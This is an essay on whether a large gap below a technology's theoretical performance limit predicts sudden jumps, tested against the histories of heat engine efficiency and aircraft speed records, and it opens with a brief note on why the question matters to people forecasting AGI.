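# Theoretical performance limits and actual rates of improvement in past technologies

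## What a performance ceiling is and what it is supposed to predict

A theoretical performance limit is the best result that a technology could reach on some measure, given the laws of physics and a few stated assumptions. Such limits often lie far above anything people have built, and the gap can last for decades or even centuries. One hypothesis is that a wide gap predicts a sudden jump, so that if physics allows a thousandfold improvement, a large part of it might arrive at once. This can be checked against the history of six technologies with well-studied limits: heat engines, aircraft, tall buildings, computers (judged by the energy they use), error-correcting codes and nuclear energy.

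The question matters to people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do, because some of them expect its abilities to jump into the large range above human level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that such a jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage. Steadier progress would leave more time to watch and respond.

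### The terms, with an invented series

Imagine a pump whose output cannot, for physical reasons, exceed 121,000 units. Its builders set these records:

| Year | Record (units) | Ceiling divided by record |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100 | 1,210 |
| 1910 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 1920 | 121 | 1,000 |
| 1930 | 242 | 500 |

The *ceiling* is the best performance on a stated measure that stated physical laws and assumptions allow, which for the pump is 121,000 units. The *frontier* is the best performance demonstrated by a given date, and in 1920 it was 121 units. The *headroom* is the ceiling divided by the frontier, so in 1920 it was 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The *improvement rate* is the proportional change in the frontier per year, and up to 1920 it was just under 1%. The *binding constraint* is whatever kept the pump at 121 units when physics allowed a thousand times more,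 whether a material, a component, a method or a cost.

Then the frontier doubled in ten years. At the earlier rate a doubling would have taken about 73 years, so the 1930 pump arrived roughly 63 years early. A single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate is a *discontinuity*, and its size is that number of years.

An *acceleration* is a lasting rise in the improvement rate. Whether one began in 1930 depends on the later records. If the records of 1940 and 1950 were 266 and 293 units, the builders had returned to their old pace after a single jump. If the records were 484 and 968, output was doubling every decade, or growing by about 7% a year. An acceleration can also happen without a jump, through small steps that arrive more and more quickly. A *feedback loop*, in which better performance of a technology speeds up its further improvement, can cause an acceleration.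 The ceiling is 121,000 units in all of these histories, so knowing it would not help anyone in 1930 tell which one they were in.

### Where a ceiling comes from

Some ceilings follow from a general law. For example, no object with mass can reach the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and this applies to future inventions as well as existing ones. A ceiling like this is very secure, but it may be so remote that it has no bearing on any machine an engineer could design.

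Other ceilings depend on the materials people know. Tungsten melts at about 3,400 °C, higher than any other metal, so a solid metal lamp filament cannot run hotter than that. A hanging wire snaps under its own weight when its length exceeds its strength divided by the product of its density and the acceleration of gravity. For steel wire that withstands 2 billion newtons per square metre and has a density of 7,850 kg per cubic metre, the limit is about 26 km. Finding a stronger or lighter material would raise this ceiling without breaking any physical law.

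People can also mistake this kind of ceiling for a law of nature. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. Researchers found a ceramic with a threshold of around 30 kelvin in 1986 and one above 90 kelvin in 1987, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The supposed ceiling applied, at most, to the kind of superconductor that physicists already knew.

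Then there are ceilings that come from the definition of a class. FAI (2024), the rulebook of the international federation that certifies aviation records, defines an aeroplane as a powered, fixed-wing, heavier-than-air craft that "derives its lift in flight mainly from aerodynamic forces". At high enough speed an aircraft stops needing lift. For level flight around the Earth, the wings must supply

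L = m(g − v²/r),

where m is the mass of the craft, g the acceleration of gravity at that height, v the speed and r the distance from the Earth's centre. The term v²/r is the share of gravity that merely bends the path around the planet. At half of orbital speed the wings still carry three quarters of the weight. At orbital speed, which is about 7.9 km per second at a height of 80 km, they carry none of it, and the craft is a satellite with wings. McDowell (2018), in *The Edge of Space*, accordingly treats the speed of a circular orbit as the upper bound for steady flight at any altitude.

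Altitude has a class ceiling too, because the air eventually becomes too thin to provide enough lift. McDowell compares a craft's weight with the aerodynamic force on it at orbital speed. The ratio of weight to aerodynamic force is R = 2/(Brρ), where r is the distance from the Earth's center, ρ is the density of the air, and B is the drag coefficient times the cross-sectional area divided by the mass. Where R is much greater than one, lifting flight is impossible. For typical satellites, the two forces balance at an altitude between 70 and 90 km.

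The choice among these ceilings greatly changes the headroom. An aeroplane that flies at 1 km per second has a headroom of 300,000 if the ceiling is the speed of light, and just under 8 if it is orbital speed. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one describes what an aeroplane could do while remaining an aeroplane. A rocket is a different technology and can exceed orbital speed.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

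Deciding whether a technology jumped requires a rule. The most developed one comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers searched the histories of dozens of technological trends for discontinuities. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. For each new record, the researchers calculate how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the gain over the last record, then subtract the years that actually passed.

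Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives a real example of a discontinuity. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That gain would have taken over 130 years at the old pace but took two, so the discontinuity is about 130 years.

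Several details of the method affect the results:

- A record needs at least two earlier data points before it can count as a jump, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.
- The researchers decide by judgement whether the earlier trend was linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage), and lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. They then take the average progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch.
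- When progress seems to have entered a faster phase, they generally start a new trend at the third point. One surprise leaves their expectations alone, and a second in a row changes them.
- A century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress in one go scores zero, because the method subtracts the waiting time.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to place the new point plainly outside it. The robust label matters because when the early data are few and scattered, a new point will often miss the best guess by decades even if nothing remarkable has happened.

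The method also leaves out measures that start from zero. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress because the earlier rate was zero. AI Impacts argues that every measure has a beginning, and that anything new and important should also produce a jump in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the cost of transport per mile. This seems right in most cases, but the researcher has to find the broader measure, and AI Impacts concedes that it may have missed some.

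### How the measure and the scale create or hide a jump

In the invented pump example, a straight line fits the records from 1900 to 1920 almost as well as an exponential curve. The linear fit has output growing by 1.05 units a year, so the gain of 121 units in 1930 equals 115 years of progress, a discontinuity of 105 years. With the exponential fit, the discontinuity is 63 years. Whether the jump counts as large or moderate therefore depends on which curve is used, and twenty years of data are not enough to decide between them.

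Charts mislead in the same way. Suppose output goes on doubling every decade after 1930. By 2000 it reaches about 31,000 units, and on a chart with a linear axis everything before 1970 lies in the lowest eighth, so growth appears to speed up suddenly in the last few decades. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the curve after 1930 is a straight line because the improvement rate stayed constant. But a logarithmic axis can make a real jump look small. If the axis runs from 100 units to the ceiling, the doubling in 1930 takes up only a tenth of the height.

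The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, is a real case of this. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But the growth of those warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and Grace puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The size of a jump also depends on where the trend is taken to begin. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds no jump of more than ten years in land speed records if they are treated as a single linear trend, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years if they are split into several.

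The choice of measure can mislead more than the choice of curve. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, carried 98 words in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. This was an enormous improvement for short messages, but Grace estimates that a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Thresholds, such as the range needed to cross the Atlantic, have a similar effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had far too little range to cross. It flew at about the average speed that the fastest ocean liner would reach in 1909, so with enough range it would have beaten the trend in Atlantic crossings by only six years. When aeroplanes first crossed without stopping, in 1919, they flew at around four times the speed of the liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the Atlantic record all at once.

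Technical measures may also jump where measures of value do not. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times more to pass that speed, so muzzle velocity might jump while value for money hardly changed. The argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts admits to not knowing how well history supports it.

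Headroom depends just as much on the measure. A machine that gets 98% of its tasks right can improve by a factor of only 1.02 if the measure is the share of correct answers. If the measure is the average number of tasks per mistake, the same machine scores 50, and the score has no upper limit. Changing the measure can therefore often make headroom look very large or very small. It helps to choose the measure before looking at the data, and to prefer one that the technology's builders were trying to improve.

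### What the claim could mean

People who argue from a high ceiling may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Headroom is necessary for large gains.
2. Headroom makes sudden gains more likely.
3. Headroom alone is enough to expect sudden gains.

A technology can make large gains only if it is well below its performance ceiling. This is almost true by definition, since no technology can pass a true ceiling. If one passes its stated ceiling, as superconductors did, the ceiling was stated wrongly. Because the claim is consistent with both large gains below the ceiling and a century of stagnation, it can rule gains out but gives no reason to expect them.

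If headroom raises the odds of a sudden gain, technologies with more headroom should have jumped more often, or further, than technologies with less, over similar periods and with similar effort behind them. Part of this pattern would appear anyway, because a technology already at half its ceiling cannot make a tenfold jump. The informative comparison is therefore among technologies that all have plenty of room, say a factor of a hundred against a factor of a million. It must also include technologies that improved slowly under a high ceiling, which a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out. AI Impacts' collection has a similar bias, because its researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They treat their counts as a loose upper bound. Where a jump followed the discovery of a new physical effect, the discovery may account for both the jump and the headroom that people saw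 above it.

The claim that headroom is enough by itself is the easiest to refute. It implies that nearly every technology with a high ceiling will jump, whatever its binding constraint. A few technologies that kept a large headroom for generations and improved only by small steps would refute it. But the claim is testable only with a time limit, because a prediction that a jump will come "sooner or later" can never be proved wrong. If a technology improves slowly for ninety years and jumps in the tenth decade, a forecaster who expected a jump in every decade was wrong in nine of the ten.

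## Heat engines and the Carnot limit

These claims can be checked against the long history of heat engines. Engineers have been improving them for three centuries, and physicists have known the theoretical limit on their performance for more than half of that time. A heat engine, such as a steam engine, diesel engine or gas turbine, takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest at a lower temperature. Performance here means efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work.

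### Carnot's result

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published a short book on how much work heat can yield. His argument starts from an ideal *reversible* engine, one without friction or wasted heat, which can run backwards and use work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. Suppose another engine got more work out of the same heat, between the same two temperatures. It could drive the reversible engine backwards, return to the hot side all the heat it had taken, and still have work left over. The pair would produce work forever without burning any fuel, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, and all reversible engines between those temperatures are equally efficient, whether they run on steam, air or anything else.

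In modern form the result is

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th,

where Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc the temperature at which it gives heat up, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The formula is later than the book. Robert Thurston, who edited the English edition of Carnot and Kelvin's *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, pointed out that Carnot wrongly assumed that heat passes through the engine without loss, and that he lacked the measurements for exact calculations. But Carnot was right that a wider range of temperature allows a higher efficiency.

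An engine with a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) can convert at most 1 − 313/373, or 16%, of its heat into work. With steam at 600 °C (873 K) and cooling at 30 °C (303 K), the limit is 1 − 303/873, or 65%.

Real engines fall short of the limit set by their fuel's burning temperature for two reasons. Friction, leaks and heat lost to the metal keep their efficiency below the Carnot limit for their operating temperatures. They also run cooler than the fuel would allow, because their materials would not survive the full heat. Fuel burning in air reaches about 2,000 °C, which gives a Carnot limit of 87% with surroundings at 15 °C. This overstates the limit, because burnt gas cools as it transfers heat, so most of the heat arrives below 2,000 °C.

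Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 worked at roughly the temperatures of the first example, so its own limit was about 16%, and it achieved about 0.5%. Losses account for a factor of 32 and low temperature for a factor of 5.4, which together give a headroom of about 175. The best power station today achieves 64%. If its hottest gas is at about 1,500 °C, its own limit is 84%, so losses account for a factor of 1.3 and temperature for only 1.04. Some of these losses are also due to the limits of materials, because gas turbines divert compressed air to keep their blades from melting.

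### Three centuries of records

| Date | Engine | Efficiency | Growth per year since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1712 | Newcomen's steam engine | 0.5% | – |
| about 1780 | James Watt's steam engine | 2% | 2% |
| 1811 | Pumping engines in Cornwall | 2% | 0% |
| 1840 | Best Cornish engines | 9% | 5% |
| about 1890 | Good steam engines | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1897 | Rudolf Diesel's test engine | 26% | 15% |
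| 1920s | Best engines | 40% | 1.5% |
| 2016 | Bouchain power station, France | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | Keadby 2 power station, England | 64.2% | 0.4% |

Efficiency rose 128-fold over the whole period, an average of about 1.6% a year. The early entries are round figures, and the series mixes measures because the Cornish figures are based on water lifted, Diesel's on work at the shaft, and those for power stations on electricity. Power companies also usually leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapour. Including it would lower the 64% figure to about 58%.

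Newcomen's method of cooling the steam inside the cylinder limited his engine's efficiency, because every stroke had to heat the metal again. Watt kept the cylinder hot by cooling the steam in a separate vessel. He also kept to low-pressure steam, and his patent, which ran until 1800, gave him control over much of what other builders could try.

The next advance came from Cornwall, where the tin and copper mines flooded and coal had to come by sea from Wales. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how mine owners began in 1811 to sponsor *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly bulletin on the design and performance of the county's pumping engines. It measured performance as "duty", the pounds of water an engine raised one foot per bushel of coal. A Cornish bushel weighed about 43 kg, so with good coal a duty of one million is an efficiency of about 0.1%. Duty rose from around 20 million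 to around 90 million in thirty years.

The engineers achieved this by raising the steam pressure and shutting off the steam early in the stroke, so that the steam in the cylinder kept doing work as it expanded and cooled. They had no theory to explain why this saved coal. They made small changes to existing designs, ran the engines day and night, and read in the bulletin what had worked elsewhere. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when the average engine improved. Engineers gained from showing good results because mines hired them job by job. Few engineers took out patents. Nuvolari finds that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when Cornwall led the field. When the engineer Arthur Woolf asked for royalties on a patented design, most mines waited for the patent to expire.

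Nuvolari dates the fast phase to about 1811–1846 and finds diminishing returns after it. Ordinary steam engines took years to match the Cornish peak, according to Farm Collector. Later compound and triple-expansion engines passed the steam through two or three cylinders in turn. This reduced the temperature swing in each cylinder, so less steam was wasted by condensing on cold metal. These engines seem to have done more to spread good efficiency to ships and factories than to raise the record. In 1878 Carl Linde, a professor in Munich, was still telling his students that steam engines converted 6–10% of their heat into work. A steam engine burns its fuel outside the cylinder, so the boiler had to hold hot steam under pressure. The strength of hot iron and the behaviour of lubricants kept that steam far cooler than the fire.

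Diesel's engine avoided this constraint by burning the fuel inside the cylinder. Steam turbines, in which a jet of steam spins a bladed wheel, eased it because they have no sliding pistons to lubricate and can use steam down to a very low pressure. Charles Parsons built the first successful one in 1884. Neumann, in a German physics handbook of the 1920s, put the efficiency of engines at about 40%, and steam power stations reached a similar efficiency around 1960.

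Gas turbines needed efficient compressors before they could produce a useful surplus of work, and then blades that could withstand the heat. A combined-cycle plant uses a gas turbine's exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, so the plant draws work from a very wide temperature range. The turbine at Bouchain runs at temperatures near the melting point of steel, according to *GE Turbine Powers French Plant That Guinness Calls ‘World’s Most Efficient’*. The efficiency record then passed from Bouchain to Nishi-Nagoya in Japan, at 63.08% according to Power Magazine's *GE HA Turbine Snags Another World Record for CCGT Efficiency*. Kelsall reports in *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency* that Keadby 2 reached 64.2%, a result verified in May 2024. GE, which built the Bouchain turbine, says that a 1% gain normally takes ten years of development. Efficiency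 rose about twice as fast as that across these records, which was still slow by nineteenth-century standards.

*Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) reports a higher figure, the German company Reverion's claim of 74.2%. But Reverion builds its plants around fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel by a chemical reaction and so are not subject to Carnot's limit. That limit is a class ceiling because it applies only to heat engines, just as the limits on aeroplanes do not apply to satellites.

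Efficiency growth has slowed recently in part because an engine that is already 62% efficient cannot double its efficiency. The ratio of work to wasted heat has no such cap. Its growth has also slowed, though less sharply, from about 5% a year in Cornwall between 1811 and 1840 to about 2% a year from 1897 to the 1920s and about 1% a year since.

### Diesel's attempt to build the ideal engine

The diesel engine is the only one in the table that began as an attempt to reach the Carnot limit. In *Die Entstehung des Dieselmotors*, Diesel (1913) recalls an 1878 lecture in which Linde explained that when a gas expands at constant temperature, all the heat it takes in becomes work. Diesel wrote a note in the margin to find out whether an engine could do this in practice. He first tried superheated ammonia vapour in place of steam and found that it needed very high pressures. This led him to the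 idea of using hot compressed air instead and burning fuel directly in it.

Diesel published his engine design in 1893. A piston would first compress air while a spray of water kept it cool, then compress it further without cooling, up to about 250 atmospheres and 800 °C. Fuel would then enter gradually enough for cooling from expansion to offset the heat of burning, keeping the temperature constant. After the fuel stopped, the gas would continue to expand and cool. Diesel gave the ideal efficiency as 73%, which matches Carnot's formula for 800 °C and 20 °C. He expected a real engine to achieve about 50%, which he reckoned was six or seven times the efficiency of the best steam engines.

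Most critics objected to the pressure. A few saw a more serious problem, which another German engineer, Otto Köhler, had described in 1887. In such a cycle, compressing the air takes nearly as much work as the expanding gas produces. Suppose that expansion yields 100 units of work and compression uses 80, leaving 20. If friction wastes a tenth of the work in each direction, 10 units are lost in expansion and 8 in compression, leaving only 2. The ideal cycle has the highest theoretical efficiency but is very sensitive to small losses.

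Diesel conceded the point within months, at least in his notes, and changed nearly every part of the design:

| | Plan of 1893 | Working engine |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | First cooled by water, then uncooled | No water spray |
| Peak pressure | About 250 atmospheres | 30–35 atmospheres |
| Air per unit of fuel | About 100 | About 14 |
| Burning | At constant temperature | At roughly constant pressure |
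| Cylinder | No cooling | Water jacket |

He concluded that in a practical machine the highest pressure mattered more than the highest temperature. Below 30–35 atmospheres the engine used its heat poorly, and above that range friction cancelled the gain. By his account, the hardest part was getting the fuel to vaporise inside the cylinder, a problem outside the scope of Carnot's theory.

Two firms, Maschinenfabrik Augsburg and Krupp, paid for the work. The first engine failed its test in August 1893. By June 1895 a redesigned one had reached an efficiency of 16.6%, according to Accelleron's *Chasing greater efficiency with the Diesel engine*. On 17 February 1897 Moritz Schröter, a professor in Munich, ran the official test. Jääskeläinen, in *Early History of the Diesel Engine*, gives the result as 26.2%, with 317 grams of fuel used per kilowatt-hour of work.

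The fall from 73% to 26% had several causes. *The Diesel Engine and Some of Its Applications* (Deane, 1911) puts the theoretical efficiency of a modified version of the cycle at 64%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Diesel Engine at 120*, 35% of the heat in Schröter's test became work on the piston, so heat loss and imperfect burning accounted for most of the difference. Friction and pumping then used a quarter of that work, leaving 26% of the heat as useful output.

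Diesel had also made a more cautious forecast in a February 1893 letter to Schröter. Assuming the largest losses he thought possible, he estimated a minimum efficiency of 30–32%. The test engine fell slightly short of this, and a later one reached 30% before the end of 1897. This estimate was much closer to the results than his ceiling of 73% or his expectation of 50%. The largest marine diesels did eventually pass 50%, after about a century.

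Whether the 1897 engine was a discontinuity depends on what one compares it with:

- Against a 10% steam engine of 1890, and the average growth since Newcomen, it was about 50 years ahead of the trend.
- IEEE Spectrum's comparison with petrol engines implies that they were at about 15% in 1897. If they held the record from 1895, the jump shrinks to about 28 years.
- If the last real record was the Cornish 9% of 1840, the jump disappears, because AI Impacts' method subtracts the 57 years of waiting.

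The 16.6% engine of 1895 would also split the first of these jumps into two of about 25 years each. It seems fairest to call this a moderate discontinuity, since the best steam engines may well have done better than 10%. Diesels were not adopted quickly. IEEE Spectrum dates the first ocean-going diesel freighter to 1911, and diesels came to dominate shipping only after the First World War.

### A lower yardstick for engines in a hurry

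An engine that reached Carnot's limit would produce no power. Its working gas would have to be as hot as the fire, and heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so no heat would enter the gas. In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn asked how efficient an engine is when it runs at maximum power.

They let the gas take in heat at a temperature T1, somewhat below the source at Th, and give it up at T2, somewhat above the sink at Tc. Heat flows in at a rate a(Th − T1) and out at a rate b(T2 − Tc), where the constants a and b describe how well the walls conduct. Everything inside the engine is ideal, so its efficiency is 1 − T2/T1. Small temperature gaps make the engine efficient but slow, while large gaps let in plenty of heat and waste most of it. Power is greatest when T2/T1 equals √(Tc/Th), which gives

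efficiency at maximum power = 1 − √(Tc/Th).

The constants a and b drop out. For the two examples above, the limit falls from 16% to 8% and from 65% to 41%. The first three plants below are from Curzon and Ahlborn's comparison. For Keadby 2, the calculation assumes gas at 1,500 °C.

| Plant | Temperatures | Carnot | Curzon–Ahlborn | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Thurrock, coal, England | 565 °C and 25 °C | 64% | 40% | 36% |
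| CANDU, nuclear, Canada | 300 °C and 25 °C | 48% | 28% | 30% |
| Larderello, geothermal, Italy | 250 °C and 80 °C | 32% | 18% | 16% |
| Keadby 2, gas, England | 1,500 °C and 15 °C | 84% | 60% | 64% |

The lower formula is much closer to the efficiencies of real plants, but two of the four plants exceed it, so it is not an upper limit. It assumes that heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference, that nothing inside the engine wastes work, and that the owner wants the most power from given equipment. Owners who pay for fuel often prefer larger heat exchangers and slower heat flow, which raises efficiency above the formula's value. Friction lowers efficiency, so the formula's agreement with older plants is partly luck, and 60% was not the limit for a plant like Keadby 2.

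### Did knowing the limit change the pace?

The sharpest rise in engine efficiency before Diesel owed nothing to Carnot. The Cornish engineers had started improving their engines 13 years before his book appeared, and hardly anyone read it at first. Émile Clapeyron restated its ideas in 1834, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made them widely known from 1849, after the rapid gains in Cornwall had ended. The efficiency of steam engines hardly changed over the next forty years, even though the theory was available.

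Some engineers did use a theoretical limit in those years, and it misled them. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the old theory of heat as a substance that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The reported duties of Cornish engines were higher, so he concluded that the reports were exaggerated. But steam at about 140 °C, a plausible temperature for those engines, allowed an efficiency of around 24%, or a duty of about 240 million. As with superconductors, actual performance had exceeded a mistaken limit. Nuvolari suggests that engineers outside Cornwall were slow to believe in the savings partly because they had no theory to explain them, so a correct theory might have helped good practice to spread.

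Headroom does not explain the timing of improvements either. Measured against the 87% ceiling, it was about 44 in both 1780 and 1811. Efficiency did not improve between those years, but it grew by 5% a year after 1811, when high-pressure steam and open reporting came together in a place with expensive coal. Headroom was around 9 or 10 from 1840 until Diesel's engine, a period that includes both the longest near-standstill and the largest jump in the table.

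Engineers who knew the Carnot limit could see that taking in heat at a higher temperature was worth pursuing and that changing the fluid could not raise the maximum efficiency, though it might still reduce losses. Diesel's case is the best evidence that this knowledge mattered, since he is unlikely to have tried such high pressures without Carnot's theory. But one engine cannot show how much later the gain would have come otherwise. Internal combustion was already improving, and by the time Diesel's engine passed the test in 1897, he had abandoned the constant-temperature burning he had set out to achieve.

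## Aircraft speed

Aircraft speed improved far more unevenly than engine efficiency. The official record rose 85-fold between 1906 and 1976, partly in one steep climb after the Second World War. The 1976 record still stands, at about one-eighth of the physical limit for an aircraft held up by its wings.

### Seventy years of records

The Wright brothers made their first flight in December 1903, flying into a gusty wind at a ground speed of 6.8 mph. They put their airspeed at 31 mph. Official speed records began in 1906. The table compares some of them with orbital speed, about 17,700 mph, which is the ceiling for winged flight.

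| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Record (mph) | Orbital speed divided by record | Growth per year since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 | 690 | – |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 127 | 140 | 26% |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 267 | 66 | 8% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 441 | 40 | 5% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 | 38 | 1% |
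| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 | 29 | 4% |
| 1955 | North American F-100C | Jet | 822 | 21 | 3% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 | 16 | 38% in seven months |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 2,070 | 8.5 | 7% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 2,193 | 8.1 | 0.5% |

Eldon Joersz and George Morgan set the last of these records on 28 July 1976 in an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane. FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) gives their speed as 3,529.56 km/h, or 3.3 times the speed of sound. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they had flown the course just as fast the day before, but cloud prevented the observers from verifying their altitude.

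The record still stands. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the federation's file on the flight, does list it as "retired by changes of the sporting code", but that refers to a change in the rules and does not mean that anyone has flown faster. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that as of 2026 no crewed air-breathing aircraft has matched it. (An air-breathing engine burns its fuel in air from outside, whereas a rocket carries its own oxygen.)

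The advance had effectively ended a decade before 1976, and the last 6% came from getting more speed out of an existing design. FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)*, the file on the 1965 record, lists the same engine model as the 1976 file, and the YF-12A and SR-71 were closely related aircraft.

### A jump of 19 years, or of four

Airspeed is one of the 37 trends that AI Impacts studied in the sample Grace describes. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (AI Impacts, 2020) finds a single discontinuity of more than ten years. On 10 March 1956 Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, 310 mph faster than the record of the previous August. Records had been growing by an average of 16 mph a year, so the aircraft was 19 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts puts average growth from then until 1965 at 129 mph a year, but this figure seems to include the jump itself, because it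 matches the growth from the 1955 record to the 1965 one. Measured from the Fairey Delta 2's record, growth was about 103 mph a year.

These figures assume a linear trend. On a proportional scale, the official record grew by about 7% a year from 1906 to 1955. At that rate, the Fairey Delta 2's 38% gain would have taken four and a half years, so it came only about four years early. At the slower 1945–1955 rate of about 3% a year, it came roughly ten years early. The change of pace is also smaller on a proportional scale. Growth rose from 7% a year (or 3% in 1945–1955) to 10% a year between 1955 and 1965, compared with an eightfold increase on the linear scale.

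A straight line is still a reasonable fit for aircraft speed records. They rose by about 15 mph a year up to 1934 and 18 mph a year from 1934 to 1955, while the annual growth rate fell from 11% to 3%. A forecaster in 1955 would therefore have done better to extrapolate a straight line than a constant growth rate, though neither method would have predicted the 1956 record.

A bigger problem is that the series counts only official records, which AI Impacts took from Wikipedia without verifying them. In November 1947 Chuck Yeager flew the Bell X-1, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, at 891 mph. No official record passed that speed until the Fairey Delta 2's in 1956. Some of the progress that the series shows in 1956 had therefore happened at least eight years earlier, in secret and in a kind of aircraft that was ineligible for the official record.

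### Which ceiling, and which aircraft

The speed of light is about 306,000 times the SR-71's record speed. Orbital speed, a more useful ceiling for aeroplanes, is about eight times the record. Even at its record speed, the SR-71's wings still carried about 98% of its weight, ignoring the Earth's rotation.

The frontier, like the ceiling, depends on what counts as an aircraft. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, twice the SR-71's speed. NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph in 2004 with a scramjet, an air-breathing engine in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. In 1981 Joe Engle steered the Space Shuttle Columbia by hand during re-entry, at speeds of up to 17,540 mph. If a gliding spacecraft with wings counts as an aircraft, no headroom remained by 1981. For crewed jets that take off from a runway, the headroom has stayed at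 8.1 since 1976.

### Propellers, shock waves and hot metal

Three physical effects restrained aircraft long before orbital speed could matter, and each one called for a different remedy.

The tip of a propeller blade moves forwards with the aircraft and also circles the hub. Its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²),

where V is the speed of the aircraft, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter of the propeller. As the tip nears the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blade, so drag rises and the propeller turns less of the engine's power into thrust. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground. At the 1939 record speed of 210 metres per second, a propeller three metres across reaches that limit at about 1,700 turns a minute. At 600 mph it reaches it at about 1,300. Designers could gear the propeller down or make it smaller, but then it had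 more trouble absorbing the power of a large engine.

As a result, the top speed of piston-engine aircraft nearly stopped improving. The 1939 record stood until 1969, and in 2017 a modified wartime fighter reached 531 mph, a gain of 13% over the 1939 record in 78 years. Jet engines removed this constraint because they have no exposed propeller and the intake slows the incoming air before it reaches the spinning blades.

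The rest of the aircraft has a similar problem. Engineers measure speed in Mach numbers, multiples of the local speed of sound. Close to Mach 1, the air flowing over the wings becomes supersonic in places and forms shock waves, and drag climbs steeply. In data from the 1940s, the power an aircraft needed per ton of weight rose rapidly between 500 and 600 mph. Sweeping the wings back delays the rise to a higher speed. Thinner wings and more powerful engines then allowed aircraft to accelerate through the region of high drag.

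Heating is harder to escape, because it grows with the square of the speed. When air comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft, its energy of motion turns into heat. If cp is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree, then

cp·T0 = cp·T + v²/2,

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air and T0 the temperature of the air that has been stopped, both in kelvin. Writing the speed v as a Mach number M gives, for ordinary air,

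T0 = T(1 + 0.2M²).

The air at the SR-71's cruising altitude is about 217 K (−56 °C). At Mach 3.2, the formula gives 217 × (1 + 0.2 × 10.24) = 661 K (388 °C). Most of the skin is cooler than this because it radiates heat and the air sliding along it does not stop completely.

*Nejslavnější americký špionážní letoun by bez pomoci Moskvy nikdy nevzlétl*, a Czech news article on the aircraft from Centrum.cz, puts the leading edges at more than 260 °C and the areas around the engines, which add their own heat, at up to 560 °C. It also says that common aluminium alloys soften permanently above 150 °C. By the formula, air brought to rest reaches 150 °C at about Mach 2.2, so a much faster aircraft needs another metal.

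To withstand the heat, Lockheed made 93% of the SR-71's airframe from titanium, which was expensive and very hard to machine. The fuselage grew 5–10 cm in flight, so the builders left gaps between the panels that closed only when the metal was hot. On the ground, fuel leaked through these gaps. The aircraft took off with its tanks partly full and refuelled in the air. Its special fuel, JP-7, was stable enough to serve as a coolant before it reached the engines.

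These problems get worse at higher speeds. At Mach 4 the formula gives 911 K, or 638 °C, and at Mach 5 it gives about 1,030 °C. At orbital speed it would give roughly 31,000 K, but real air does not get that hot because its molecules break apart and absorb much of the energy. Spacecraft survive re-entry because it is brief and a heat shield protects them. An aeroplane cruising at such speeds would have to withstand the heat for as long as it flew.

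### The price of speed

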